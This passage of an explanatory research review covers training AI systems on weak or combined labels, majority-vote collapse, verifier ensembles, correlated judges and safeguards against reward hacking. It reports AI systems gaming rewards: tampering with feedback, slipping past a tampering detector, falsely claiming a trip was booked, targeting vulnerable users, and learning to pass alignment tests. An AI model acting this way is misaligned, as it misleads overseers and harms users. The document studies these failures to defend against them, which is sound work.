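The comparison leaves out questions on which every response is wrong or every response is right, because true answers produce no update there, although the votes often do. If all 16 responses are wrong but disagree, the most common wrong answer still earns a reward. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base kept the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised *R* from 0.43 to 0.75. The additional errors had no clear common direction, but there was much more error to cancel out.

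The match is also limited to single updates at the points the team examined, and training on true answers still gave better final results. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority among 64 responses rose from 0.747 to 0.772 after 20 steps with majority votes and to 0.845 with true answers. The gap was much smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by 24 points with majority votes and 26 with true answers. Training on majority votes therefore mostly made the model give its most common answer more consistently, while training on true answers also made that answer correct more often. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so errors within each batch probably do not explain it.

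Small errors may add up over many steps. Errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-answer updates and 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would for unrelated errors, even over the nine steps the team measured.

The training runs also lasted just 26 steps with two updates each, whereas accuracy on DAPO began to fall only after 400 to 600 steps. The randomness of the model's output rose sharply after step 15, and the team did not study what happened beyond that point.

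### When one answer wins everywhere

The two sets of results are compatible if errors start out specific to each question and later become consistent across questions. At first, a model that gets two problems wrong usually gives different wrong answers for different reasons, so the errors cancel across the batch. If it learns to answer 1 to everything, every wrong label rewards that same habit, and the errors don't cancel however large the batch is. Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, so this explanation remains an inference from separate experiments.

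Such a habit could start on hard problems. Suppose 29 of the 32 responses to a problem each give a different wrong number, while the other three contain no serious attempt and just answer 1. The answer 1 wins the vote, and those three responses get the full reward. On the next hard problem, the serious attempts again scatter over other numbers, and 1 can win again. Each win makes 1 a more common answer, and so more likely to win the next vote.

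This fits another result from Shafayat and colleagues. When they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. This held whether they chose the easiest problems by using true answers or by the strength of the initial majority.

The collapse also depends on the labeller changing during training. Before training, few responses to the sugar question would have been 0, so that answer would probably have lost the vote. By step 846, training had changed the votes as well as the answer being labelled, which makes this an extreme case of labeller influence. When Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model instead, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy.

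However, the model at first learns less per step from fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues compared majority votes by the original model with votes by the current model after 20 training steps. The original model's votes were right almost as often (on 33 percent of questions, compared with 35 percent), but training on them produced only 63 percent of the update that true answers would have produced, compared with 98 percent for the current model's votes. But using the current model's votes also allows the model to end up giving the same answer to every question.

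### Detecting the change during training

The simplest measurement is the number of different final answers across all the questions in a batch. Ye and colleagues found that this number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. The model eventually gave the same final answer throughout a batch, and even across batches. A developer can count answers without knowing which are right, and can compare the share of the most common answer with its share at the start of training. But because the count falls along with accuracy, it may give little advance warning.

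Agreement among a model's answers to a question is a poor substitute for accuracy, because agreement can also be high when the model gives the same answer to every question. On the easy third of DAPO, the average reward settled at around 0.9 and accuracy held up. On the full set, the reward also jumped, but accuracy collapsed.

Counting answers also misses errors that have a common cause but produce different answers. A model that never converts minutes to hours gives a different wrong number for each journey, so its answers remain varied while majority votes reinforce the mistake. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to do worst where many questions share a misconception. Their measure of coherence would reveal such an error, but calculating it requires the correct answers.

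A small set of trusted labels can reveal both kinds of failure if it includes the affected questions. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their true answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved most of the improvement.

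## Which assumptions of data programming carry over

Training on weak labels has improved models in some experiments and ruined them in others. Data programming has a proof that combining unreliable label sources works under stated conditions. A developer might hope to combine test suites, AI judges and user ratings the same way and train a model on the result. The argument for doing so has five premises.

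1. Better than chance: each source is more likely to accept a good output than a bad one.
2. Independent errors: once the true answer is fixed, one source's error says nothing about another's.
3. Fixed judgment: each source judges any given item in the same way for as long as the labels are in use.
4. Similar items: the items on which the developer estimated the sources' accuracies resemble the items to be labelled.
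5. Sufficient votes: the votes contain everything needed to identify the truth, so reading the item as well would add nothing.

The conclusion is that the combined signal is safe to optimise, meaning that training which raises the score also raises quality.

Ratner and colleagues state versions of the first, second and fifth premises as explicit conditions. The other two are built into their model, which gives each labeling function a constant accuracy and draws every item from one distribution. Their theorem bounds a classifier's loss on that same distribution. It does not cover a system that produces new items in response to the labels, so the conclusion requires judgment to stay fixed and items to stay similar throughout training.

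Labeller influence breaks the fixed-judgment premise. Selection breaks the similar-items premise, even if every source judges each item exactly as before.

If the sufficient-votes premise were exactly true, a trained system could not exploit any labelling error. Suppose a programming trick always passes the tests but never solves the task. Anyone who recognises the trick in the code knows that the program fails, which the votes do not show, so the premise is false. If only one program in 10,000 in an archive uses the trick, the premise is nearly true and the error hardly affects the archive's labels. But training can make the trick common, and the same error can then determine the outcome.

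### The premises in five cases

The independence assumption is doubtful in every row of the table, even before anyone uses the labels. The last column therefore lists the first assumption that fails because the labels are used.

| Case | Better than chance | Independent errors | Fixed judgment | Similar items | Sufficient votes | First failure in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived posts | Usually, on a familiar subject | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, within the archive | Roughly | None |
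| Live platform | At first | No, if someone buys several kinds of reaction | No | Not for long | Not during a campaign | Fixed judgment, through an effect like labeller influence |
| User ratings of a chatbot | On average, but not for every user | No, because users share tastes | No | No | No, because users miss some errors | Similar items, through selection, if users already like the bad reply; fixed judgment, through labeller influence, if it has to mislead them |
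| Majority votes | Not on hard questions | No | No | No | No | Fixed judgment, through labeller influence |
| Fixed test suite | At first | Doubtful, because tests share gaps | Yes, unless the system tampers with it | No | No | Similar items, through selection |

For archived posts, the main danger is shared errors, which are caused by neither selection nor labeller influence. On a live platform, fake shares or the platform's own ranking can change a story's label even though the story itself stays the same.

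The first premise to fail may do less harm than one that fails later. In majority-vote training, the first update changes the voters, but Wilson and colleagues found that the votes still gave nearly the right update after 20 steps. The leaky tests in Zhang's coding study accepted many wrong programs but did little damage. The five premises are meant to guarantee safety, so when one fails, the developer loses that guarantee, but training may still go well.

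### Weaver: choosing among a model's answers

The strongest evidence that data programming carries over to AI comes from Weaver, a system that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) built to find the correct answer among many attempts by the same model. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, they had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The first response was right 68.4 percent of the time, but at least one of the 100 was right on 91.9 percent of questions.

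Weaver combines the judgments of 33 verifiers. Some are reward models, which predict how much people would like a response, and the others are language models asked whether a response is correct. Weaver works in five steps.

1. Every verifier scores every response.
2. Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into votes to accept or reject. It sets the thresholds using trusted labels for about 1 percent of the questions, which can be as few as 5 to 10. The same labels give an estimate of the share of responses that are correct.
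3. It removes verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing.
4. It estimates how often each remaining verifier accepts correct and wrong responses, using the rates at which pairs of verifiers agree.
5. It combines the votes into a probability that each response is correct, and chooses the response with the highest probability.

The fourth step uses the same logic as the agreement calculation for news labels. If errors are independent, the share of responses that two verifiers both accept should be

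*p* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *b*₁ × *b*₂

where *p* is the share of correct responses, *a* is a verifier's true positive rate and *b* is its false positive rate. Suppose 70 percent of responses are correct, one verifier accepts 90 percent of these and 30 percent of wrong ones, and another accepts 80 and 20 percent. Both should then accept 52.2 percent of all responses. Weaver searches for the rates that best fit the equations for every pair, along with each verifier's overall acceptance rate.

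Someone who writes a bad labelling function can rewrite it, but Weaver's verifiers are ready-made models, and some are very poor. The team first excluded reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, because too many bad sources can reverse the calculation's answers. When between 20 and 80 percent of responses are correct, Weaver also drops any verifier whose acceptance rate falls outside that range. In a separate test of this filter, average accuracy rose from 79.4 to 85.2 percent. Most of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which accuracy rose from 52.0 to 72.7 percent.

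| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote among 100 responses | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among 100 responses | 91.9% |

Weaver gained about four fifths of what a perfect verifier would have added to a majority vote. A simple average of reward models gained almost nothing over the first response, so Weaver's gain depended heavily on which verifiers it used and how it weighted them.

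The trusted labels also improved accuracy. Average accuracy was 79 percent with every threshold fixed at 0.5, about 84 percent when the team used labels for 1 percent of the questions, and about 87 percent with labels for 5 percent. Using more labels did not improve it further.

The result does not show that the verifiers' errors were independent. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.03, but this may mean that many verifiers were weak. Adding verifiers also helped less and less, which the team attributes to shared biases on hard questions. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) extends Weaver to verifiers that can abstain and keeps the independence assumption.

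Weaver succeeded at choosing among responses from a model that did not change. Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave it to future work to use Weaver's labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Why choosing is less risky than training

Two assumptions that training makes less accurate are nearly true by design when Weaver chooses an answer. The verifiers' parameters are frozen, so the responses cannot change how the verifiers judge. Weaver also estimates the verifiers' error rates on the same pool of responses from which it chooses, so the estimates apply to the items being judged.

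Best-of-*N*, which chooses the highest-scoring of *N* responses, makes any particular output at most *N* times as likely as in a single response. Suppose a model uses a trick in 0.01 percent of its responses, and the verifier always gives those responses the top score. With 100 responses per question, the chosen response uses the trick about 1 percent of the time.

Training can multiply this effect because each round starts from the result of the last. Suppose a developer keeps the higher-scoring of two responses, trains the model to reproduce the winners perfectly, and repeats. Each round nearly doubles the share of a rare trick. The trick makes up 9.7 percent of responses after 10 rounds and 96 percent after 15. Fifteen rounds have the same effect as picking the highest-scoring of 32,768 responses from the original model.

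*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning as ways to use a reward model. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical, to measure how far each method moved the outputs from the original policy. For best-of-64, the divergence is at most about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and in some runs the score from a larger reward model fell while the training objective kept improving.

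Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on how much a choice among *K* candidates can exaggerate quality. If the judges' average score has no constant bias and extreme errors are rare enough, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2 × *v* × ln *K*)

on average, where *v* measures the spread of the error in the judges' average score. When *v* is 1, the limit is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase raises it by only 41 percent. The guarantee does not cover training in which the policy and the errors change together, because the error distribution that it depends on may no longer hold.

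Choosing among too many candidates can still do harm. In the example, a response using the trick would be chosen 63 percent of the time if the model wrote 10,000 responses to each question. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality under best-of-*N* rises and then falls as *N* grows, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that, in models that control robots, candidates with overestimated scores are more likely to be chosen as *N* grows. Weaver's results therefore support choosing among a limited number of responses, and the safe number depends on how rare the exploitable outputs are.

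### Whether more sources solve the problem

A developer who accepts that one judge is easy to exploit might add more judges, hoping that an output that misleads one will not mislead the rest. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is roughly

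*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9 percent of items.

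Using better models does not reliably reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. They were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five weaker open models counted as 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

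*Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes cases in which a small group of judges shares a weakness that the others lack. In these cases, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

These studies measured errors on fixed sets of items. Eisenstein and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against several reward models at once. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but the reward models disagreed more when scoring outputs from a policy trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

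This disagreement is useful because an output that exploits one reward model may get a low score from another. The team built ensembles of five reward models and first used them to choose among sampled summaries. When scored by a larger reward model, the chosen summaries beat the original model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90 percent with five from separate runs. Ensembles also reduced the damage in reinforcement learning.

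Using an ensemble of reward models did not remove the problem, because the models shared some preferences. Training a chatbot for helpfulness against an ensemble raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries trained for general quality doubled in length and copied more from the original text, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All members of the ensemble scored these habits too highly.

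A correlation between the reward models' errors measured before training can therefore be misleading, because training moves the policy away from the old mix of outputs and toward outputs that all the models overrate. A developer who relies on that correlation is also assuming that the new outputs are similar to the old ones.

The same thing happened with judges from different model families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics by asking a model whether each answer was correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, but it fell sharply when training continued. The model had learned to repeat its answer and use empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion". The researchers then averaged the judgments of four models, including three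 frozen ones from other families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement between judges cannot reveal a preference they all share. Suppose every judge adds 0.3 points for confident wording that does not improve an answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores would be the same if confident answers really were 0.3 points better, so only outside evidence or an extra assumption can tell the two cases apart.

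Their own experiment supports a modest role for ensembles. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Averaging their scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one judge. No more elaborate way of combining the scores did clearly better than the average, including the method from *CARE* (2026), which is meant to model the causes of shared errors. Only 3 percent of the answers were correct, so the comparison might come out differently if a stronger model wrote them.

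### Whether gaming is unavoidable

If no source measures some part of quality, no way of combining the votes can recover it. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that this makes gaming unavoidable. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of their job that nobody measures.

In their model, quality has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them. An AI system divides a limited amount of effort among all the dimensions. For a dimension with a true value of *w* and a reward of *r*, the system acts as if its value were

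- λ × *r* + (1 − λ) × *w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ) × *w* if the evaluation does not

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goals.

Suppose a system writes reports, and clarity and accuracy matter equally, but the evaluation covers only clarity. The true value and the reward are both 1, λ is 0.5, and quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 each. The system instead acts as if clarity were worth 1 and accuracy 0.5, so it spends 80 on clarity and 20 on accuracy. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5 percent.

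Wang and Huang prove in their first theorem that this always happens under their assumptions. Dimensions outside the evaluation never get more than the ideal effort, and total quality is below the ideal. But they compare the system with an ideal one, not with the same system before training. If training also made the system more capable, with 120 units of effort split in the same proportions, total quality would be 14.7, which is higher than the best possible result with 100 units. The distortion may also be tiny. In the original example, the loss is about 0.1 percent when λ is 0.1.

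The theorem also depends on what counts as covering a dimension. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But if that score equalled total quality, a system that maximised it would choose the ideal split. So a score has to respond correctly to every part of quality, but it does not need a separate number for each.

The second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add a new dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses one tool's output correctly in another. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions evaluated falls toward zero.

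That much follows from the assumptions, but the paper also concludes that gaming gets worse without limit. This conclusion relies on the first theorem to show that distortion grows as coverage falls, which it does not. With the same values as in the report-writing example, the loss is 5.1 percent of ideal quality when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, 3.5 percent when it covers a tenth, and 0.5 percent when it covers a hundredth. An evaluation that covers very little has little effect in this model because the system still divides its effort correctly among the dimensions it leaves out.

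The paper also offers an index for predicting which dimensions a system will neglect, but its predictions can be wrong too. If the reward for clarity in the example is 0.9, the index predicts that the system will spend less than the ideal 50 units on clarity. The system actually spends 78, because accuracy gets no reward.

Both theorems assume that the evaluation stays the same, so they concern selection. Wang and Huang separately conjecture that a system will start to spend effort on weakening its own evaluation once its capability passes some threshold, and that making the system more capable could then make the results worse for the developer. They have only a partial proof, which also assumes that evaluation covers less as systems become more capable.

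However, a system does not seem to need great capability to influence its labeller. In the experiment with simulated users, a small model learned within a few training cycles to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. The argument for a threshold assumes that weakening the evaluation takes effort away from useful work, but a false claim takes no more effort than an honest one. Even a weak system may learn to mislead the labeller when doing so takes no extra effort.

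## Safeguards and what each one assumes

No known safeguard restores all five premises of data programming. Each addresses a particular failure and relies on an assumption that training can also break.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted anchor | Other signals change their meaning | The system cannot affect the anchor |
| Worst-case combination | Sources share errors | Limits on the error rates still hold for new outputs |
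| Decoupled feedback | Labeller influence | An action cannot raise the score of that action alone |
| Repeated measurement | Error rates drift | The sample includes enough of the affected cases |
| Limited optimisation | Selection | Exploitable outputs are rare among high-scoring ones |
| Reserved signals | Failures go unnoticed | Training on other signals does not spoil them |

### An anchor with a known meaning

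A developer with many unreliable signals can calibrate them against a single reliable one. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They estimated how likely a user was to value a notification, given everything the user did with it, such as opening it, replying or watching a video. Nobody can observe value directly, so they chose an anchor, which is a reaction with a known meaning. Their anchor was a click on "See less often", which they assumed users would never choose for a notification they valued.

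The anchor can be used to interpret other reactions. Suppose half of all notifications are unwanted, and users click "See less often" only on unwanted ones, for a total of 5 percent of all notifications. They therefore click it on 10 percent of unwanted notifications. If 1,000 notifications received a reply and users clicked "See less often" on 10 of them, then at that rate about 100 were unwanted, so a notification with a reply has about a 90 percent chance of being valued.

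The general method does this for every pattern of behaviour *b*. If *V* is 1 for a valued item and 0 for an unwanted one, and *A* records whether the user clicked the anchor, then

P(*b*, *A*) = P(*b*, *V* = 1) × P(*A* | *b*, *V* = 1) + P(*b*, *V* = 0) × P(*A* | *b*, *V* = 0)

This gives one equation for a click and another for no click, which is enough to find the two unknowns, P(*b*, *V* = 1) and P(*b*, *V* = 0). The solution is unique as long as users click the anchor at different rates on valued and unwanted items. The team also assumed that clicking the anchor does not affect other behaviour, and that the steps leading to a click add no further information about value. To estimate the click rates, the team assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those an algorithm chose.

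The results depended heavily on how the team modelled the links between behaviours. For example, users often open a notification before deciding they dislike it. With this link left out, watching a video lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the content from 50 to 25 percent, but with it included, watching raised the estimate to 77 percent. The team preferred the second version because its results were more plausible, but did not check them against what users said they valued.

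Re-estimating the model can correct for selection. If a system learns to write clickbait, more users will open a notification and then click "See less often", so the estimated value of an opening will fall. This stops working if the system can affect the anchor, which here is the "See less often" click. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 notifications with replies are now unwanted, but the system words them so politely that users click "See less often" on only 2 percent of those. That again makes 10 clicks. At the old click rate of 10 percent, 10 clicks imply 100 unwanted notifications, so the estimated chance of value is still 90 percent, although the correct figure is 50 percent.

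"See less often" is an engagement signal, so it would be a risky anchor for a system trained on the result. For a chatbot that books trips, the airline's record of the booking would be a safer anchor. Giving more weight to signals that are hard to game, as in the model of competing producers, makes manipulation less rewarding but does not establish what any signal means.

### Training against the worst possible labels

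*Adversarial Label Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2018) replaces the assumption of independent errors with a limit on how often each source is wrong.

1. The user states a maximum error rate for each source, such as 30 percent.
2. An imaginary adversary labels the training items in whatever way makes the classifier look worst. Its labels must be consistent with the limits, so it can contradict a source on at most 30 percent of items.
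3. Training adjusts the classifier to do better on those labels, the adversary chooses new ones, and the process repeats.

In symbols, the method looks for the classifier *f* that solves

min over *f* of max over *y* of error(*f*, *y*), subject to error(source *i*, *y*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every source

where *y* is the adversary's set of labels and *b*ᵢ is the limit for source *i*. If the limits are correct, the true labels are among those the adversary could have chosen. The classifier's real error on the training items therefore can't be higher than its error on the worst labels.

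In Arachie and Huang's method, copying a source gives it no extra influence, because labels that satisfy the error limit for one copy satisfy it for all of them. They tested this on a fetal heart rate task, using one good source and a growing number of copies of a bad one. The method's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while a classifier trained on the average of the sources got steadily worse. But preparing for the worst case can waste good information. With three different sources on the same task, the method was 80 percent accurate and simple averaging was 94 percent accurate.

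For those figures, the researchers used error rates measured with true labels. When they instead set every limit to 30 percent, the results on many tasks barely changed, even though some sources were wrong nearly half the time. On the heart-rate task, however, accuracy with three sources fell from 80 to 66 percent. If the limits are much too low, no set of labels satisfies them all, so the method has no solution.

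For a system in training, the limits must hold for the outputs that training will produce. In the earlier example of a trick that always passes, the verifier is wrong on 21 percent of outputs at the start, so a limit of 25 percent is correct. The verifier's error rate rises to 30 percent when the trick makes up 12 percent of outputs, and to 60 percent when it makes up half. Both rates exceed the limit, so the true labels are no longer among those the adversary can choose, and the guarantee no longer holds. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to know in advance how high the error rate could rise.

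### Separating an action from its score

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies systems whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned many points but lost every race.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any reward could be wrong in any way, every system's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible system. This is because two opposite explanations always fit the observations. In the paper's boat-racing example, the lagoon where the boat collects high reward may be as good as that reward suggests, or the reward may be wrong and the lagoon terrible. A system that does well under one explanation does badly under the other.

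In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns the reward for a situation only by being in it, so if a situation inflates its own reward, the system gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the system learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, while a cleaning robot is in the kitchen, a person could tell it that standing in the shower is useless, even if the shower short-circuits the robot's reward sensor.

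The system can learn the true rewards if it can ask about every situation from at least one place known to be safe. Otherwise, it needs reports on each situation from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most two could be corrupt, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and form a majority. This requires a reliable limit on how many reports the system can corrupt but, unlike data programming, does not require independent errors.

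Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method.

1. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. A supervisor scores the other, which is called the query.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on its score.

Suppose a system can either help, which deserves a score of 1, or manipulate the supervisor, which deserves 0 but raises the next score by 5. It currently takes each action half the time.

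| Training method | Average score for helping | Average score for manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 5 |
| Decoupled | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Decoupled, if manipulation raises only its own score | 1 | 2.5 |

Ordinary training favours manipulation. With decoupling, manipulation adds an average of 2.5 to the score of any action the system asks about, so helping still leads by 1 point. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is correct whenever the distortion adds the same amount to the score for every query.

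The case in the last row of the table violates that condition. So would the conspiracy videos in the example of Bob, because they make him approve of conspiracy videos in particular. Even then, helping would still score higher if the system manipulated only 10 percent of the time, since the undeserved bonus would average 0.5. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions while they are rare, but have not proved it.

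The method was tested in a simulated world where a character collects apples. The program stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the character could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
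| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the character cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval. The supervisor's score already reflects an action's long-term consequences, so the system has no reason to set up later opportunities to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level seen with secure rewards. The penalty failed because the character learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed in 46 percent of episodes.

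Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder, since they must judge actions without seeing the results. The experiment did not test how well people can do this, because it used a network trained on the true rewards in place of the supervisor. A person has to read a chatbot's reply to rate it, so a persuasive falsehood can mislead the rater even if no user ever receives it. Decoupling also doesn't address selection, because a supervisor who likes flattery will overrate it in a query too.

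### Measuring the errors again

A developer can also check a random sample of outputs during training and recalculate the verifier's error rates. An audit before training cannot replace this, because the untrained model may rarely produce the outputs that later cause trouble.

The number of trusted labels needed to estimate an acceptance rate *p* to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, is

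*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.05²

This is largest, at 385, when *p* is 0.5. Youden's index (J) uses one rate for good outputs and another for bad ones, and the uncertainty in the two rates adds up.

| Goal, with 95 percent confidence | Checked items needed |
|---|---|
| One acceptance rate to within 5 points | 385 |
| Acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, each to within 5 points | 770 |
| J to within 5 points | 1,538 |
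| At least one conversation from a group with 2% of conversations | 149 |
| At least one conversation from a group with 0.1% of conversations | 2,995 |

A developer can't select only bad outputs in advance, so if one output in ten is bad, finding 385 bad ones takes about 3,850 checks. Ten rounds of measurement would take ten times as many, and errors can spread between rounds. In the arithmetic experiments, the model learned within about 50 steps to exploit the verifier's tolerance for near misses.

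Smaller samples can still reveal a large change. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 174 problems, so their accuracy estimates had a margin of error of about 7 points, but the sample was enough to find where accuracy peaked before collapsing.

Random samples are much less useful for detecting harm to a small group. When 2 percent of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target those users and treat the rest well. The chance that *n* random conversations include none from that group is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 149 conversations. A sample of that size includes three conversations from the group on average, and a reviewer could easily dismiss one bad reply among 149 as an accident. If the chatbot misbehaved in only half of its conversations with the group, the developer would need 299 random conversations to have a 95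 percent chance of seeing a bad reply. Collecting 385 conversations from the group, enough to estimate one rate for it, would take about 19,250 random ones.

Sampling heavily from users who may be at risk is more efficient, but the developer has to know who they are. The chatbot in the experiment identified them from short background descriptions. A developer could therefore send it the same request with many different descriptions and compare the replies. This would still miss any group whose distinguishing feature the developer didn't think to vary.

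### Limiting optimisation

If high scores become less reliable the harder a system is trained to maximise them, a developer can accept good scores rather than seek the highest. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from all the options above a threshold instead of the best one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 0.1 percent of situations have a false reward. In the worst case, a system that always takes the highest reward ends up in one of these situations and gets almost no true reward. The best threshold for a quantilising system is about 0.968. The analysis assumes that at least 3.2 percent of situations reach this threshold. At most 3.2 percent of those have false rewards, so the system's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94.

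That result depends on exploits being rare among the high-scoring options. A model can add the word "python" to almost any answer, so when the verifier accepts every answer with that word, exploits may greatly outnumber legitimate answers. Choosing at random among the accepted answers would then give little protection.

Another approach is to stay close to a reference policy for which the reward is known to be informative. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation of *r* on the reference policy's behaviour. As Arachie and Huang do with labels, they train against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. If training raises the measured reward by *g* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

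*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

standard deviations, where χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and *g* is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the guaranteed improvement is 0.34. If χ² is 2, the formula gives −0.01, so training may have made the system slightly worse. The same increase in measured reward is therefore more trustworthy when the system has changed less to achieve it.

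The correlation provides no information about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, and the theorem excludes policies that show it. Some trained policies in the experiments did so anyway, and Liu and colleagues left those cases out of their worst-case scores and reported how often they occurred separately. They also had no principled way to choose *r*, so they tried several values in each of five test environments and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. If *r* is too high, the guarantee may be false, but if it is too low, the system may become too cautious to improve much.

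### Keeping some signals out of training

A developer can also reserve a signal for checking the system and never use it as a reward. The simulated-user experiment instead used its judge to filter conversations for the training data, and the chatbot learned to get past the judge.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses a calculation to compare testing finished models with training models to pass the test. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only to reject finished models, 9 percent of runs produce an aligned model that passes and 9 percent produce a misaligned one that passes, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.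 But if training rewards passing, and a misaligned model can easily learn to pass, nearly every model will pass and the chance will probably stay near 10 percent.

Rejecting models is expensive because only 18 percent of runs pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one passing model. Rejection helps only if some of the methods work. If 1 percent of them produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

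A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also make more models aligned in the first place. It expresses the trade-off in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

If training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, that would be better than the 50 percent from rejection, even if the test became useless. If it raised the share only to 30 percent, rejection would be better. A developer who can do only one training run may still prefer the 30 percent, because there would be no second model to choose if the first failed.

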